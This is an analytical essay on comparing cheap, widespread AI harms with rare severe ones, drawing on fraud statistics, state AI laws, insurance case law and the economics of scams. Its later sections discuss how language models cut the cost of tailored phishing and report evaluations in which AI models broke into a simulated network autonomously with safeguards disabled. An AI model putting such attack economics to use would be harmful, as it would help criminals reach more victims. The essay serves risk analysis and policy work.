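# Weighing AI harms that spread cheaply against AI harms that are severe

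## The question and the quantities it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm on very different scales. A criminal can use it to fake a video call and take millions of dollars from one company, or to write millions of text messages and take a few hundred dollars from each person who believes one. A fault in one widely used AI model could disrupt thousands of businesses on the same day. Some people also fear that AI could help an attacker kill many people at once. Governments, AI developers, insurers and police forces have limited money and staff, so they have to weigh harms that are severe but rare against harms that are mild for each victim but very common, and decide which to deal with first. Economists who study cybercrime, criminologists, insurers, safety regulators and moral philosophers have all worked on parts of this comparison, mostly without AI in mind.

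### One video call and four million frauds

In January 2024 a clerk in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. According to police, the clerk was the only real person on the call (RTHK, 2024). The others, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people, and the fraudsters had modelled them on genuine past online conferences. The clerk followed instructions and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million; Fortune, 2024) to five local bank accounts.

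The thieves who stole from Arup deceived people instead of breaking into the firm's computers. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called this "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). After the theft, Greig was curious and tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes, and he did not find the result very convincing.

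By contrast, British banks and card issuers confirmed 4.06 million cases of ordinary fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body. Losses came to £1.28 billion, or about £315 a case. The most common type, in which a thief uses stolen card details to shop online, accounted for 3.2 million cases, with an average loss of about £132, according to figures UK Finance (2026) released to the press. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, cost about £670 each.

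American figures are similar in size. Quartz (2026) reported a median loss of $700 among people who told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that they had lost money to an impostor in 2025. The FTC attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impostors to text messages that demand payment of an overdue road toll.

These totals cover fraud with and without AI. In a foreword to the British report, Jonathan Frost and Kamlesh Harry, who work for two companies that sell fraud detection, write that criminals already use AI to "scale and refine attacks". They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a language model can write a toll message and answer the replies at very little cost.

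About 36,000 people would have to lose $700 each to match what Arup lost on one call. Whether those losses are as bad as Arup's, worse, or not really comparable depends on several things besides the dollar total.

### Severity and scalability

*Per-incident severity* is how much harm one incident does, regardless of how many incidents occur. The severity of the Arup fraud was $25.6 million, and it would have been the same whether or not the gang went on to target another firm.

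*Scalability* is how far the number of victims can grow without the cost of harming them growing in proportion. It depends on the *marginal cost per victim*, which is what it costs an attacker or a faulty system to harm one more person. If C(n) is the total cost of harming n people, the marginal cost of the next one is C(n + 1) − C(n). This is tiny for the sender of toll messages, because the text already exists and messaging another thousand phone numbers adds little cost. The Arup gang had to pick a firm, find recordings of the right executives, prepare the video and have bank accounts ready to receive the money. They would have to repeat most of that work for the next target. Judging by Greig's 45 minutes, the video now seems to take little of the total effort.

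The definition also covers harm that nobody intends. If a company deploys a faulty AI model to a million customers, it spends almost nothing extra when the fault affects one more of them.

Severity and scalability vary independently, because severity is a property of the incident and scalability of the method. People often talk as if they were opposite ends of one scale, with Arup at one end and the toll message at the other. The Arup case did look severe and rare when it happened. In June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary, Chris Tang, told legislators of only three deepfake cases since the year before (The Standard, *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*). One of the other two was a loan fraud of HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup sum.

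But some harms both spread easily and are severe. The clearest evidence comes from investment fraud, where scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to the person reading it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 4,356 investment-fraud complaints in 2025 with a reported link to AI. Losses came to $632 million, an average of about $145,000 per complaint, which is more than 200 times the median impostor loss.

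Executive impersonation may be moving the same way. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists companies, hospitals and banks among the alleged victims (the magazine is Australian, so the figure is probably in Australian dollars). Sorting AI harms into severe ones and scalable ones leaves no place for harms that are both, which should be the most worrying.

### Expected annual harm and uplift

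To compare harms that differ on both axes, analysts usually begin with *expected annual harm*, which is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the average harm per incident. For criminal harms the number of incidents itself breaks into three parts, which gives the basic identity:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × success rate × harm per success

Suppose 100 gangs each send 2 million messages a year, 1% of the messages find a victim, and each victim loses $600. That makes 2 million victims and $1.2 billion in losses a year. Doubling any factor doubles the losses, so in this arithmetic a tool that makes each message twice as persuasive is as bad as one that doubles the number of gangs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues build on the same four factors in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) to express the risk of a cyberattack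 as expected economic damage per year.

Every factor is an estimate, and some are poor ones. Fraud victims, for example, report few of their losses. The FTC received reports of a little over $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024, but *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, puts the true cost for that year at up to $195.9 billion.

The identity gives total harm. *Uplift* is the harm, or the ability to do harm, that AI adds to what was possible without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline estimate of the same harm with little or no AI. Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways uplift can arise: attacks succeed more often (efficacy uplift), attackers launch more of them (volume uplift), or attackers can reach larger and better defended victims (target uplift).

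Probably not all of Arup's $25.6 million loss was uplift, though nobody can say how much was. Executives fell for impostors before deepfakes existed, and they still do without a faked video call. In 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore-based firm sent $36.3 million to fraudsters who posed as the firm's chairman on WhatsApp, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). That is over $10 million more than Arup lost, and the method requires only a messaging account. At Arup, the deepfake may have won over a clerk who, according to Fortune, was suspicious at first. If so, AI raised the fraud's chance of success but not the amount at stake.

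Crime statistics do not settle the matter either. The FBI counted 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, a fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint, and about $224,000 in the 135 complaints that mentioned AI. The difference does not establish that AI increased the losses, because 135 is a small number, many victims never learn that AI was involved, and gangs that target bigger firms may be more likely to use AI.

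### Four illustrative harms

The four harms in the table are fictional, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow. None is a forecast.

| Illustrative harm | How often | Harm when it happens | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Automated scams | 2,000,000 victims a year | $600 per victim | $1.2 billion |
| B. Tailored executive impersonation | 200 incidents a year | $5 million per incident | $1 billion |
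| C. A fault in a widely used AI model | 2% chance a year | $2 million at each of 10,000 firms | $400 million |
| D. An AI-assisted mass-casualty attack | 1 in 10,000 chance a year | 100,000 deaths | 10 deaths, or $100 million at $10 million a life |

Harm A resembles the toll messages, with a loss close to the American median. Harm B resembles the Arup fraud, but it happens regularly and each loss is a fifth as large. For C and D, the second column gives a yearly probability, since neither event happens in most years, and the last column is that probability multiplied by the damage. The $10 million per life in D is an assumption, used here only to put deaths and dollars in one column.

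A ranks first and D last by expected dollar losses, but other ranking rules change that order. The figures are also total losses, including any that would have occurred without AI. If nine-tenths of the losses in A would have occurred anyway, the uplift from AI in A is $120 million, and A drops from three times the size of C to less than a third of it. This assumes that C, a fault in an AI model, could not happen without AI.

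### What drops out of the multiplication

Expected annual harm summarizes each row of the table as one number, which leaves out some information that matters a great deal for choosing between the rows.

The first quantity is the correlation between incidents. Harm C has an expected cost of $400 million a year because there is a 2% annual chance that all 10,000 firms suffer together, at a cost of $20 billion. If the firms instead used 10,000 unrelated AI systems, each with its own 2% annual chance of a $2 million failure, the expected cost would be the same. But about 200 firms would then have a failure each year, and in nineteen years out of twenty the total would be between roughly $345 million and $455 million. A government or an insurer could budget for that. With Harm C, it would pay nothing for decades and then owe $20 billion at once.

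Insurers care more about this difference than about the average. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. He called the latter a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

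The average also doesn't show the *tail*, the part of a risk that lies in rare, very large losses. Harm D has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, but in any given year it kills either no one or 100,000 people. Common frauds have a tail too. About a million people reported impostor scams to the FTC in 2025, and roughly four in five lost nothing. The remaining 200,000 or so lost $3.5 billion in total, an average of about $17,500, which is 25 times the median of $700. Quartz notes that some victims lost more than $1 million. So "a few hundred dollars each" correctly describes the typical victim of a mass scam but leaves out most of the money. The FTC attributes the growth in reported losses from all fraud since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in people who lose $100,000 or more.

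The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. British banks refund nearly all victims of unauthorised fraud, in which the thief makes the payment. When criminals tricked customers into making the payment themselves, banks returned 61% of the money in 2025, according to UK Finance. A refund moves the loss to a bank, which can absorb it more easily than a household can. Arup, which had over 18,000 employees, told the Financial Times that its financial stability and operations were unaffected, in a statement also quoted in Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. The theft came to about $1,400 per employee, and none of them had to pay it. The FTC's Patty Hsue describes people who receive a fake security alert from their bank and move all their money to "protect" it, including their retirement accounts. One of them might lose a hundredth of what Arup lost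 and have nothing left to live on.

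## Deciding what counts as one incident

Expected annual harm stays the same however an analyst groups the victims. Harm A, the automated scams, costs $1.2 billion a year whether it is counted as two million incidents or one. But many institutions look at the size of each incident, not the annual total. Legislators write rules that apply only above a certain loss per incident, police forces decide case by case what to investigate, and an insurer may pay only the part of each loss above a fixed sum. They have to define an incident before they can judge its severity, and that definition can determine how harms rank before anyone estimates the losses.

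Suppose that 100 gangs carry out the scams in harm A and that each takes an equal share.

| What counts as one incident | Incidents a year | Loss per incident |
|---|---|---|
| One victim's loss | 2,000,000 | $600 |
| One gang's work for the year | 100 | $12 million |
| All the scams together | 1 | $1.2 billion |

Harm B, the executive impersonations, is 200 frauds of $5 million each. If each victim counts as one incident, B is more than 8,000 times as severe as A. If each gang counts as one incident and a different gang commits each of the 200 frauds, A is more than twice as severe as B. If ten gangs commit all 200, each gang takes $100 million and B is again more severe. Harm C, the fault in a widely used model, is either a $2 million incident at each firm or a single $20 billion incident across all of them.

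### "A single incident" in state AI laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy from an online archive of AI laws, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or, with no meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft by false pretense.

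The law does not define a single incident. On the most natural reading, each deceived person is a separate incident, so harm A consists of two million losses of $600 and comes nowhere near the threshold. A lawyer could argue that one burst of messages is a single incident, but the drafting history counts against that. In July 2025 the bill covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That wording would have treated one gang's whole campaign as a unit. By September the bill no longer included "scheme" or "course of conduct", and California courts often take such a deletion as a sign that legislators did not want the effect of the missing words. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways the bill had become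 narrower to meet opponents' concerns. The list refers to tighter definitions in general terms but does not mention this deletion.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, counted related incidents together, at least for cyberattacks. The April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) used nearly the same phrase in June. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), refers instead to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". For crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight,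 the final bill required only that $500 million of damage result from the model's conduct, and did not mention incidents.

New York started with a broad definition of a single incident and later dropped it. As legislators first passed it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered cases where a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Thousands of separate crimes could together meet that threshold if they all traced back to one model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor,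 Alex Bores.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. The New York State Senate's amended text repeals the earlier article and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the words "single incident". Justine Gluck calls the two definitions identical in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum. The amendment became law in March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

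The table shows how each text applies to harm A, assuming that one frontier model runs all the scams with little enough supervision to meet each text's condition on human oversight.

| Text | What it adds together | If one group runs all the scams | If 100 unrelated gangs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | All damage from the model's crimes, from $500 million | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE, as first passed | All damage the developer's model enables, from $1 billion | Covered | Covered |
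| SB 53, July 2025 draft | One incident, scheme or course of conduct, above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered ($12 million each) |
| SB 53 as enacted and RAISE as amended | One incident, above $1 billion | Probably not covered ($600 each) | Not covered |

The assumption about supervision is generous. If people run the scams and use the model only to write messages, SB 53 leaves out harm A however we count incidents. It also leaves out an ordinary version of harm C, in which a model gives wrong answers because of one fault. The resulting $20 billion loss is far above the threshold, but giving wrong answers is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists.

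There is a reasonable case for the narrow unit. Any product with enough users will eventually play some part in $1 billion of crime. Email passed that point long ago, and few people would call it a catastrophic risk. It is also easier for a developer to test whether its model could help with one enormous attack than to forecast everything that millions of users will do with it. The drawback is that a single operator could use an autonomous model to steal $1.2 billion in small sums without the law treating the theft as a catastrophe.

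### One offender, 20,000 victims

Police forces have the same difficulty with small frauds. *Micro-Frauds* (2010), by the criminologist David Wall, describes how computer networks allow an offender to take a little money from a great many people instead of a lot from one bank. Each theft is too small to justify an investigation. The victims live in different places, often far from the offender, so no police force sees enough of them to notice that the total is large. Wall connects this to an old legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles").

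Each gang in harm A has 20,000 victims a year. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so if the victims were spread evenly and all of them went to the police, a typical agency would receive about one report a year about each gang. An officer with one $600 complaint and a foreign phone number would be right to work on something else. If all 18,000 agencies made that decision, the gang would keep the $12 million it takes each year.

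Crime-recording rules mostly favor counting in small units. In England and Wales, the Home Office's general rule is one crime per victim, so a gang that defrauds 20,000 people has committed 20,000 crimes. In the FBI's national reporting system, an incident consists of the offenses that one offender, or a group acting together, commits at the same time and place. Under its "hotel rule", a thief who breaks into ten rooms in one hotel has normally committed one burglary, while ten break-ins at separately rented apartments are ten burglaries. The FBI's definition of an incident works well for a robbery, but a scam that reaches people in fifty states over twelve months has no single time or place, so the system has no natural way to record it as one incident.

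Federal courts use a much larger unit when they sentence the offender. Under the US sentencing guidelines, the punishment for fraud depends heavily on the total loss, including losses from other offenses in the same course of conduct or common scheme. Under the official commentary, offenses belong to a common scheme if at least one substantial factor connects them, such as shared accomplices, a shared purpose or a similar method. A gang member held responsible for the whole scheme would be sentenced on the basis of a $12 million loss. Both units are useful, because one shows the number of victims and the other shows the scale of the offender's conduct. But the investigation comes before sentencing, and at that stage the police see only a $600 loss.

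Britain partly addresses this by collecting fraud reports centrally. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, run by the City of London Police, searches reports from across the country for recurring bank accounts, phone numbers and websites. The decision about whether to investigate is then based on the group of losses instead of each loss alone. This only helps with losses that people report.

### One event or one cause

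Insurers have fought in court for decades over what counts as one loss because so much money depends on it. A policy often has a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, and a limit, the most the insurer will pay for each loss. Customers with many small losses want to combine them so that they pay only one deductible, while customers with one enormous loss may want to split it so that they can claim up to the limit twice.

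A British case from 2003 looks a lot like harm A. Salespeople at the Lloyds TSB banking group had given customers bad advice about pensions, and the group paid about £125 million in compensation to some 22,000 people, none of whom received more than £35,000. Its insurance had a deductible of £1 million per claim, so it would pay only if claims were combined. The policy combined claims that arose from a single act or omission or from a related series of them, and the group argued that its failure to train and monitor its staff connected the claims. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that each customer had lost money because of a separate piece of bad advice, so the insurers owed nothing.

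A London judge had reached the opposite result a year earlier in another pension case, *Countrywide Assured Group v Marshall*. The policy grouped losses by their original cause, and the judge accepted that poor training was a single cause. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), Lord Mustill had explained why the two kinds of wording differ. An event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause can be much looser, such as a state of affairs or a person's mistaken belief. A policy that refers to an "originating cause" therefore lets a court look further back for something that unites the losses.

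The same disaster can be one event under some insurance policies and two under others. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, Larry Silverstein, was insured for about $3.5 billion per occurrence and argued that the two planes were two occurrences. Some insurers had agreed to a form that treated losses from one cause, or from a series of similar causes, as one occurrence, and a jury found that they owed for one. Other insurers' policies lacked that definition, and a second jury found that they covered the attacks as two occurrences.

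Reinsurers, which insure insurers, often use an *hours clause* for natural catastrophes. All the losses that a storm causes within a fixed period, commonly 72 hours, count as one event, and the insurer making the claim can usually choose when the period starts. This avoids disputes over whether a storm that weakened and strengthened again was one storm or two. An hours clause would suit a computer worm that spreads around the world in a day, but it would divide harm A, a steady year of fraud, into about 122 events of roughly $10 million each, with arbitrary boundaries between them.

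### What AI incident reports count

Organizations that collect reports of harm from AI have not settled on a unit either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a definition in 2024 that covers an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system leads to harm, so a whole scam campaign can be one AI incident. The European Union's AI Act, from the same year, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to outcomes such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. This definition has no dollar threshold and does not mention a series. Losing $600 hardly looks like serious harm to property, but losing $1.2 billion certainly does, so whether harm A qualifies again depends on the unit.

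Elsewhere, the AI Act does group violations. It defines a "widespread infringement" partly by common features, such as the same operator using the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time. This grouping shortens the deadline for a report from 15 days to two, but it does not help to decide whether many small losses are serious.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases mostly from news reports, groups cases more heavily. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed that a new case should count as a "variant" of an existing incident if it has the same causes, involves the same AI systems and produces similar harms. This keeps thousands of nearly identical cases from making the others hard to find. But the number of incidents in the database is then a poor measure of the number of people harmed,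 and a reader who ranks harms by counting entries will underrate the ones that repeat most.

### Testing for a common cause

When an institution opens a separate file for each victim of a campaign, it ends up with a large number of small files. Many contain the same bank account or the same odd phrase, and each decision to close one is reasonable, but the total appears only in annual statistics, too late to prompt an investigation.

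Lumping can combine losses that have no common cause into one large total. "AI scams cost $1.2 billion" suggests a single disaster even if 100 unrelated gangs each caused 1% of the loss, in which case no single arrest would prevent more than that 1%. The total also makes a steady yearly loss look like a sudden one, like harm C.

A useful way to decide whether several harms count as one incident is to imagine removing their supposed common cause and ask how much of the harm would stop. The answer depends on which of several possible causes is removed.

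- **Same actor.** Removing one gang from harm A prevents $12 million of losses, less whatever its rivals then steal from the same people. By this test harm A is 100 campaigns.
- **Same tool.** Suppose that 90 of the gangs rent the same scam kit, a package of software, scripts and contact lists. Together they steal $1.08 billion, which is just above the figure in SB 53. If only 80 of them rent it, the total is $960 million, just below. Investigators will often not know which is true.
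- **Same model.** Suppose that all 100 gangs write their messages with one company's model. Removing it prevents at most the uplift, or $120 million if AI accounts for a tenth of the losses, and less if the gangs can switch to another model the same afternoon. Adding up everything that a model touched greatly overstates what it caused.
- **Same flaw.** The 10,000 firms in harm C may never have heard of each other and may file 10,000 separate reports. Fixing the fault in the model would still have spared all of them, so this is one incident of $20 billion.

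These answers conflict because a single $600 loss can be counted under a gang, a kit and a model at the same time. Which grouping to use depends on what the person ranking the harms can act on. Detectives can arrest a gang and a developer can fix a flaw, while an insurer worries about anything that could make many of its customers claim at once. Adding totals from different groupings would count some losses twice, because the $1.08 billion that passes through the scam kit is already part of the gangs' $1.2 billion.

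The safest practice is to record each victim separately and note the actor, tool, model and flaw where known. Anyone can then combine the records as a decision requires. Breaking up a total later is much harder if nobody kept the separate records.

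## Estimating what it costs to harm one more person

Each gang in harm A took $600 from each of 20,000 people in a year. Whether it could do the same to 200,000 people next year depends mainly on how much each additional victim would cost the gang. Police records contain little information about this cost, so economists who study cybercrime start from the attacker's costs and income and ask which attacks would be profitable.

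### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divided attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. He wanted to explain why most of the nearly two billion people who used the internet came to no harm in a given year, even though many had hardly any security.

A *scalable attack*, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) is well below 2 × C(N). In a *targeted attack*, the attacker does separate work for each person, so C(2N) = 2 × C(N). Security teams make a similar distinction when they use SSVC, a method for deciding which software flaws to fix first, to check whether an attack is "automatable".

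In one documented campaign, spammers sent 350 million emails and took in about $2,800. Herley assumed that they only broke even, so the emails also cost about $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person at the US minimum wage could approach only 386 people.

An attacker's income is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who fall for the attack and the average amount taken from each victim. A targeted attacker reaches fewer people than a spammer, so earning as much requires a higher success rate, richer victims or both. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, and each victim of the targeted attack loses 1,000 times as much, the targeted attack must succeed ten times as often.

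Better persuasion alone rarely makes up for reaching far fewer people. Herley cited an experiment with phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get people's passwords or money. Generic emails fooled 16% of recipients, and emails tailored to the recipient fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. Even with that improvement, an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people would need to take about 22,000 times as much from each victim to take the same total.

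Targeted attackers therefore need rich victims. Wealth has to be concentrated enough that a few hundred people are worth more to a thief than millions of others. It also has to be visible, because an attacker who cannot tell who is rich does no better than one who picks names at random. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. That looks too low, since well over a tenth of households exceeded the average in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, but the argument requires only that most people fall below the average. Arup was a good target on both counts, because a firm with 18,000 employees plainly has money and its executives appeared in recordings that the gang could copy.

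Most people escape attack mainly because they are not worth an hour of a criminal's time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank security questions. The name of a customer's dog will occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that work on one person would lose money if tried on everyone.

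### When an attack pays

A simple condition captures most of this:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

Here N is the number of people the attacker approaches, p is the share who lose money, v is the average amount taken per victim, c is the cost of one approach, and F is the fixed cost, such as software or a contact list, which the attacker pays once.

Suppose a scam succeeds with 0.5% of the people it reaches and takes $600 from each victim, so an average call brings in $3. If a person makes each call at a cost of $5, the gang loses $2 a call. If software makes each call for $0.10, the gang earns $2.90 a call and recovers a fixed cost of $29,000 after 10,000 calls.

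| | Human caller | Automated approach |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per approach | $5 | $0.10 |
| Profit per approach when p = 0.5% and v = $600 | −$2 | $2.90 |
| Lowest success rate that pays when v = $600 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Lowest loss per victim that pays when p = 0.5% | $1,000 | $20 |

The last two rows show that a lower cost per approach raises profits and also widens the range of people worth targeting. The human caller has to concentrate on people who are fairly easy to fool or fairly well off. The automated gang can also target people who would almost certainly hang up, and people with only $20 to lose.

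The result is sensitive to p, the success rate, which is usually the least certain number. At the 1% rate assumed for harm A in Section 1, an approach brings in $6, so even a caller who costs $5 per approach makes a dollar. An analyst whose estimate of p is off by a factor of two can therefore be wrong about whether a scam staffed by people would exist at all, though the automated version is profitable either way.

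Fixed costs determine which groups are worth attacking. With F at $29,000 and a profit of $2.90 per approach, a scam that imitates a small credit union with 2,000 members would lose money unless the fixed cost fell below $5,800. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, reports signs of the same reluctance among hackers. It predicts that attackers who face a large initial cost for each new attack tool will delay building one, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and mostly use only one flaw in each version of a program. Data on two million recorded attacks supported these predictions.

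Holding p and v fixed while multiplying N by 50 would be a mistake. A scam that makes $2.90 per approach attracts other gangs, who approach the same people and make them wary. Herley made this point about stolen passwords and hijacked computers, whose prices fell as mass attacks increased the supply. In the example, new gangs could keep entering until only one approach in 6,000 succeeded.

The condition applies only to people who want money. Harm D, the mass-casualty attack, depends instead on whether someone who intends it can afford F and has the skill to carry it out. AI that lowers F could make such an attack possible for someone who could not have managed it before. Harm C, the fault in a widely used model, has no attacker. Each additional firm exposed to the fault is a customer who pays the developer, so the marginal cost per victim is negative.

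### Tailoring without the labor

In 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would loosen the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. Criminals could send a crude message to millions of people or a convincing one to a few, because convincing messages took human research and writing. If software did that work, more people could launch such attacks, more often, and against targets who had not been worth the effort before. In the profit condition, the attacker would get the high p of a targeted attack at close to the low c of a scalable one. This was a forecast, since language models could not hold a conversation at the time.

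*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to hacking. In its model, the value of an attack is the profit from each victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it. Criminals concentrate on popular software because a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Language models could reduce the fixed cost enough to make the less popular program worth attacking.

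Language models could also increase the profit from each victim. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attackers make the same demand of everyone because it would take them too long to work out what each person would pay most to protect. A language model could search the files and work that out.

Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on a public collection of half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared language models with a conventional tool that companies use to find sensitive data before it leaks. The tool processed the whole collection for about $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but about 30% of its results were wrong. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100, and one of them found more than 600 passwords, with fewer than 5% of its results wrong. A language model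 also found material that a search for fixed patterns would miss, including evidence of an executive's affair with another employee.

So the better method cost at least 40 times as much. Carlini and colleagues calculated that it would still be worth using if a password was worth more than $0.40 to the thief, or a credit card number more than $4.48. They assumed that a person could weed out wrong results for free, which favors the conventional tool because it produced many more of them.

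Reading one employee's mail cost an average of 40 to 67 cents, compared with one cent for the older tool. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, and based their argument on falling prices. One small model they tested was already more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

They also pointed out that mistakes matter less to criminals than to most users of AI. A hospital cannot tolerate a model that makes things up in one case out of ten, but a thief whose attempts fail that often just takes in 10% less.

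Phishing trials bear more directly on the success rate. In the first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), between 19% and 28% of recipients clicked a link in a generic email, and 30% to 44% did so when GPT had written it. Emails that skilled people wrote using a set of rules drawn from specialists' experience did much better, at 69% to 79%.

A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested software that researched each target, built a profile and wrote the email without help. The click rate was 54%, the same as for human experts. It was 56% when a person assisted the software, and 12% for a control group that received arbitrary phishing emails. The four groups had only 101 participants in total. If the groups were about equal in size, the true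 rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 73%, so the trial cannot show that software and experts are equally good, but it does show that both did far better than arbitrary emails.

The automated emails were 4.5 times as effective as the control emails, the same ratio Herley used in 2010. He dismissed it as too small to make up for the people a targeted attacker could not reach. An attacker can now get that gain and still reach nearly as many people.

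If a cruder scam succeeds once in 2,000 approaches and still takes $600 from each victim, an approach brings in $0.30 on average, or $0.20 after the $0.10 cost. If tailoring multiplies the success rate by 4.5, an approach brings in $1.35, so tailoring increases the gang's profit as long as it adds less than $1.05 to the cost of each approach. At the American minimum wage, $1.05 pays for less than nine minutes of research, but judging by the Enron test, it pays for a lot of reading by software. The example assumes that payments increase in the same proportion as clicks. None of these trials measured that, and many people who click a link will stop before they send money.

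### The price of breaking into a network

Carlini and colleagues' 2025 view that language models were unlikely to help skilled, well-funded groups rob a single large victim is now out of date. They held it because the models were still worse than experts at finding flaws. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from the hardest simulated company network yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no route in that the designers had planted for a model to find.

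Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, were $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The $168 is the cost of using the model for one successful break-in under favorable conditions. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards, gain a first foothold and avoid notice, and the $168 doesn't include the cost of these steps or of anything after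 the break-in, such as collecting a ransom.

Even so, the figure is useful as a rough lower bound for one part of c. The institute had estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through an earlier and easier network, which comes to $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If one break-in in 100 leads to a ransom payment, an attacker who spends $2,000 on each needs an average payment of $200,000 to break even, while one who spends $168 needs only $16,800. Plenty of dental practices and small manufacturers could pay that, so cheaper attacks can make small victims profitable targets, as well as the large ones that Murray and colleagues had in mind when they wrote of target uplift.

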